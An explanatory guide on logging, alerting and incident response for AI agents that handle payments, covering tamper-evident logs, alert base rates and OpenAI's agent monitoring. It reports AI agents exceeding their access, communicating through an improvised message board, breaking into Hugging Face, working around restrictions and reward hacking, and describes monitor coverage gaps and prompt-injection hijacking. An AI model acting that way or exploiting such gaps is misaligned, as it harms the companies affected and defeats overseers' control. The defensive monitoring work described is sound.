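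The finance office could use the same approach after a bad payment to Tarn Packaging if it had kept a full record of the agent's work. It could restart the agent on a copy of the ledger from just before the payment and add a note that nobody had verified the new account number. If the agent stopped, the office would know that a clearer warning might have prevented the loss. If the agent paid anyway, better instructions wouldn't be enough, and the office would have to remove the agent's permission to pay.

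## Logging, alerts and response when agents are at work

The finance office can restart its agent from just before a bad payment only if it kept a full record at the time. The four lines in Ines's name wouldn't be enough, because they leave out the agent, the request and everything the agent read. Many companies have this problem. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed to know how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

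### What each entry should contain

Suppose the payment to Tarn Packaging went through the divided process, in which Ines's agent submits the request, Ruth approves it and a separate program releases the money. The log entry for the release might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213, at 09:05:12 |
| User | Ines |
| Agent | invoice-agent, with its model version |
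| Chain of delegation | Ines → invoice-agent → payment program, under grant 7731 |
| Request | "Pay Tarn's invoice to the account on file" |
| Action | Release €18,400 to Tarn Packaging for invoice TP-2093, with the full account number |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the rules, because the account has been on file for over 30 days |
| Approval | Ruth, 09:04:50, by security key, for this exact payment |
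| Result | Accepted by the bank at 09:05:14 |

An investigator can check whether Ines's request covered the agent's action. If it didn't, the source of the account number can help show whether the agent overstepped on its own or was hijacked, so the log entry should record the source of any detail that could redirect money.

The software around the agent should write each log entry when the action happens. An agent that keeps its own log could omit a step or describe it wrongly, and a summary due at the end of a job may never be written if the job crashes. The log should also include refused actions. If an agent tries five ways to change a bank account, somebody should review the attempts even if they all fail.

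Jing's test system writes a record when the gate decides, when the executor acts, when a receipt comes back and when the system closes the case. If a bank never replies to a payment request, the log contains a decision and an execution but no receipt, so an auditor can find the payment on a list of unresolved actions.

The agent's full transcript is too long to include in every log entry, so the office can store it separately, with the documents the agent read, and put a digest of it in the log. Access to the transcript should be tighter than access to the log, since the transcript may contain suppliers' bank details and Ines's mail. The log should include the grant's number but never the token, because anyone who read the log could try to use the token.

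### Tamper evidence

A digest can tie Ruth's approval to one payment, and it can also tie log entries to one another. Each entry includes the digest of the one before it:

digest of entry n = H(contents of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

where H is the hash function. If someone later changes €18,400 to €1,840 in entry 48,213, the digest of that entry changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 48,214. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the digests of all the later entries.

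Even if each log entry includes a digest of the one before it, someone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recompute the later digests in seconds, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that still checks out. The office should therefore send the latest entry number and digest every few minutes to someone who can't edit the log, such as an outside accountant. Any change to an entry older than the last digest sent would then be obvious. Neither the agent nor the person who administers its permissions should be able to edit the log.

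A chain of digests reveals changes to the log but doesn't prevent them. It also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every action produced an entry.

### Records lost when several programs write at once

Missing entries turned out to be a real problem in Jing's system. When the benchmark ran one action at a time, every action left a complete set of records. Then Jing had several processes write to the same log at once:

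| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

If two programs add to a file at the same time, one entry can overwrite the other or be written into the middle of it. Nobody attacked the log in this test, and the programs reported no failure.

The loss is worse for an investigator than it looks from the percentages, because each action leaves four records. If each record had the same independent chance of being lost, all four would survive about 67% of the time with two programs writing (0.9034⁴) and 22% of the time with eight (0.6868⁴). These figures are rough, because real losses probably come in clusters. An office that runs eight agents with a shared log could easily lose the record of the approval.

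Jing fixed the problem by adding a lock that lets only one program write at a time and forcing each entry onto the disk before the next write. No entries were lost in five repetitions at each number of programs, up to eight. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, but this delay is trivial for payments.

A damaged line can also go unnoticed later, since the software that read Jing's log skipped any line it couldn't interpret. A separate check has to count the skipped lines and alert someone. The finance office can also check the log against the bank statement, which doesn't depend on the office's own software. Every payment on the statement should have a log entry, so if the bank lists 200 payments and the log has 197, three payments are missing from the log.

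Controls that read the log can slow down as it grows. Jing's executor looked up approvals in the log, and finding a new one took 164 milliseconds once it had 50,000 lines. Reading from the end of the file cut the time to less than a millisecond.

### What counts as unusual for an agent

Several baselines that companies use to spot unusual employee activity don't work for agents. A login at 3 a.m. is unusual for Ines, but an agent using her credentials may run every night. Some monitoring tools recognise people by their typing rhythm, which doesn't work for an agent that calls the finance system directly. Activity on her account while door records indicate that she is at home isn't necessarily a problem either, since the agent may be working without her.

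Peer comparison also works badly when the peers are copies of the same agent, because one attack can change them all in the same way. If a hidden instruction in a common invoice template hijacks all ten copies of an invoice agent, they will still resemble one another. It is better to compare their behavior with the same task last month, or with a different model given the same invoices.

Ines and her agent also need separate activity histories, which delegation makes possible. If the agent exports 500 supplier records every Friday under her login, the software will treat such exports as normal for her, and she could later take the same records without triggering an alert.

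The most useful baseline for an agent is the type of task. An agent pays hundreds of similar invoices, so its normal behaviour can be narrower than a person's:

| Measure | Usual when paying one invoice | Worth an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sequence | Read the invoice, order, delivery record and supplier record, then enter the invoice and submit the payment | A search for passwords, or a new supplier |
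| Spending | An amount that matches the order | A weekly total for the supplier far above normal |
| Data volume | Four records read and none sent outside | 500 records read, or any sent outside |

To score a tool sequence, software can use the agent's past tasks to estimate how likely each step was, given the step before it. A common measure of surprise is

surprise = −log₂ P(next step | current step, task type)

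Suppose that in 10,000 invoice tasks, after reading the supplier record, the agent entered the invoice 9,500 times, searched the mail 490 times and tried to create a supplier 10 times. The surprise is then about 0.07 for entering the invoice, 4.4 for searching the mail and 10 for creating a supplier. The software can add up the surprise of each step to score the task and compare that score with those of other tasks of the same type. A step that has never happened before needs a small assumed probability, or its score would be infinite.

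A new kind of task has no history against which a company can compare the agent's actions. Jing cites a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that requires an agent to declare what it intends to do before it receives access. The company can then compare the agent's actions with its declaration. The company still needs to check the declaration, since an agent could declare a harmful plan and follow it exactly.

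Spending limits should cover all the company's agents together, since several normal totals can add up to an abnormal one. The time window should be short, because an agent may finish a month's work before a daily score is ready. Whenever the model changes, the office should rebuild the baseline by running the new version on old invoices. Otherwise, the update could set off hundreds of alerts, or staff could dismiss a real problem as an effect of the update.

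None of these measures would reveal a false invoice for a normal amount that the agent processed in the normal way.

### The alert load at 100,000 actions a day

Consider a larger company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, as Anthropic measured for Claude Code's two-stage classifier. On an average day it produces

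false alerts = 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400

true alerts = 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

Only about 2% of the alerts are correct. Alerts about employees have the same base-rate problem. Reading all 408 alerts at 20 minutes each would take 136 hours, or a full working day for 17 people. For half the alerts to be correct, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 12,000.

A more sensitive monitor isn't necessarily better. With the error rates of the classifier's first stage alone, the company would catch about 9 harmful actions a day instead of 8, but would also get 8,500 false alerts.

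Monitors that read entire agent logs have a similar problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by defeating the purpose of its task. The models also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This means 40% of the alarms were correct, but that share would fall sharply at a company where misconduct was much rarer than in the study.

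The other harmful actions, between one and two a day on average, produce no alert. Staff who read 500 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day would come across a harmful one only about once every four months. Planted test cases, like the false payments used to check Ruth's attention, give a much faster estimate of the miss rate, provided they resemble real failures.

#### Triage

The company can reduce the review work by grouping alerts before anyone reads them. A blocked agent often tries again, so one misunderstanding may set off six alerts that an analyst can settle together. Grouping can also help analysts catch a harmful task when the monitor misses some of its actions. If the task involves three harmful actions and the monitor's errors are independent, it misses all three only 0.5% of the time. The real rate is likely higher, because a monitor that misreads the user's request once will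 probably misread it again.

The analyst should read alerts in an order based on how much the company could lose and how soon. An alert about a payment due in ten minutes comes before one about an invoice entry that staff can correct next week, even if the entry looks stranger. A model can gather the background for each alert, such as the supplier's earlier account numbers, so that the analyst spends three minutes on it instead of 20. At that speed, 408 alerts would take about 20 hours, which is manageable for a company this size.

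#### Automatic blocking

Blocking an action as soon as an alert appears gives the analyst time, but most of the actions it holds up will be legitimate. If p is the probability that an alert is right, L the loss that a block would prevent and c the cost of wrongly holding up an action, blocking is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

With 8.3 true alerts and 400 false ones, blocking is worthwhile only if L is at least 48 times c. Holding back a payment of €18,400 therefore makes sense if a needless delay costs less than about €380, and a late payment to Tarn Packaging would rarely cost that much. Blocking a €40 order for printer paper saves very little, so the company could let it through and review it later.

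The 2% is an average over every kind of alert. An alert about a new account number is more likely to be right than one about an unusual search, so the company should estimate p separately for each kind once it has enough cases. It could then sort its responses like this:

| Alert | Immediate response | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unverified account | Block the payment | Before it can go ahead |
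| 500 records read for one invoice | Pause the agent | Within minutes |
| Unusual email to a known supplier | Hold the email | Within the hour |
| Odd but reversible change in the ledger | Let it through | Later, in a batch |

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misaligned behaviour. The monitor was another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), the monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. OpenAI gave the same figure for how quickly more serious cases went to a person, so the two figures may measure different things.

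OpenAI's monitor reviewed actions after they had happened. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, they would take about 2,000 more in half an hour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster review could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they take effect.

The system covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. OpenAI said its agents could be too eager to work around restrictions, but that it had seen no motives beyond the assigned task.

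A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, far fewer than the 408 in the example. OpenAI counts whole sessions instead of single actions, and the figure leaves out alerts of lower severity. People could keep up with that many alerts, but the count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported themselves, which is a modest test because employees report only what they notice.

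Monitoring coverage varied with the kind of traffic. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates for the summer. About 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75% to 94% of other agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

A monitor's real catch rate depends on its coverage as well as its miss rate:

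share of harmful actions caught = coverage × (1 − miss rate)

A monitor that misses 17% of the harmful actions in the traffic it covers would catch 82% of all harmful actions at 99.2% coverage, but only 62% at 75% coverage. This assumes that harmful actions are equally common in the traffic it doesn't cover. Extending coverage can therefore help more than improving the model that reads the logs.

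*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test by outside testers who had access to OpenAI's code and staff. They found weaknesses in the system as of July.

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out a layered monitoring system. The first layer is activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The next layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a response by people. The order resembles triage, with quick checks first and slower ones for suspicious cases. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now also monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

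### Seven weeks from observation to response

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before then. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, gives these dates from the company's technical report:

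- In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, OpenAI dealt with the problem only after agents attacked its own systems on 19 July. That was about seven weeks after the first observation, in May, and 22 days after the alert. Mowshowitz adds that the team that made the May observation didn't escalate it. OpenAI concluded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

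*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An extra day would have been valuable, but the June alert came weeks before OpenAI intervened. A better detector wouldn't have helped if the people on call had made the same decision again.

They may have had what seemed a good reason at the time, since odd behaviour is common in a test of hacking skills. The finance office could face the same difficulty with an agent that often does slightly strange things but still gets the invoices paid. It can lower the risk by keeping the agent paused unless a named person gives a written reason to let it continue. On the same day, a second person should read that reason and any earlier alerts about the agent. OpenAI has since included a more centralised response process in its plans.

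The company also has to decide in advance who may stop an agent. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the results, while the head of security should be responsible for how quickly the company can stop it. In the finance office, Ruth could hold both roles, with someone to cover for her when she is away.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

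Suppose an alert at 14:10 shows that Ines's agent has read 500 supplier records while paying one invoice. The agent has started two sub-agents, and six payments are waiting for the bank's evening run. The office could respond in five steps.

1. Pause the agent and leave Ines's account alone. The gate refuses every new action by the agent, and the authorisation server stops issuing tokens to it. Ines can keep working, which matters because she may be the only person who knows which of the six payments are genuine. If the agent used her login, stopping it would mean locking her out too, just when the office needed her help. Pausing is also better than shutting the agent down, because a shutdown can erase whatever the software was holding in memory.

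2. Revoke the sub-agents' grants. The chain of delegation in the log identifies both sub-agents, including any that have already passed work to others. Some of their tokens may keep working for a while, so the gate should refuse their actions too.

3. Stop the queued actions. The six payments no longer need the agent, because the payment program will send them on its own authority. Ruth should hold everything that the agent or its sub-agents put in a queue, including emails, scheduled jobs and automatic retries. She should also ask the bank about any payment it has already received.

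4. Preserve the records. The office copies the log, the transcripts, the agent's memory files, its instructions and the documents it read. It also notes the versions of the model and the rules, and suspends any automatic deletion. Someone who doesn't manage the agent should keep the copy and its digest. This should happen before anybody cleans up, because deleting a poisoned memory file could destroy the only evidence of where the instruction came from.

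5. Repair the damage, then the cause. Staff should check everything the agent did since the first suspicious step, and restore any altered account numbers before they release the payments on hold. They should also look for other agents that read the same document. Ruth can ask the bank to recall any false payment.

The first three steps should take minutes, so the office needs to practise them on a test account. During a drill, staff might find that the "pause" button stops the main agent but leaves its sub-agents running.

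Reading the preserved records can take much longer. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine after the Hugging Face break-in, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), they used AI models to read the transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on the work. That is about $300 per transcript. They also had to consider whether the models' summaries were reliable. A finance office with a well-organised log can reduce this cost by finding the entries for the affected payments and reading only the transcripts behind them.

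Before the invoice agent returns to work, the office should turn the failure into a permanent test. The test could use the same PDF and a copy of the ledger, and every new version of the agent would have to handle the PDF without reading 500 records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar response. When limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new evaluations. Once the test is in place, the agent should return in stages, first with permission to read, then to enter invoices, and only later to request payments.
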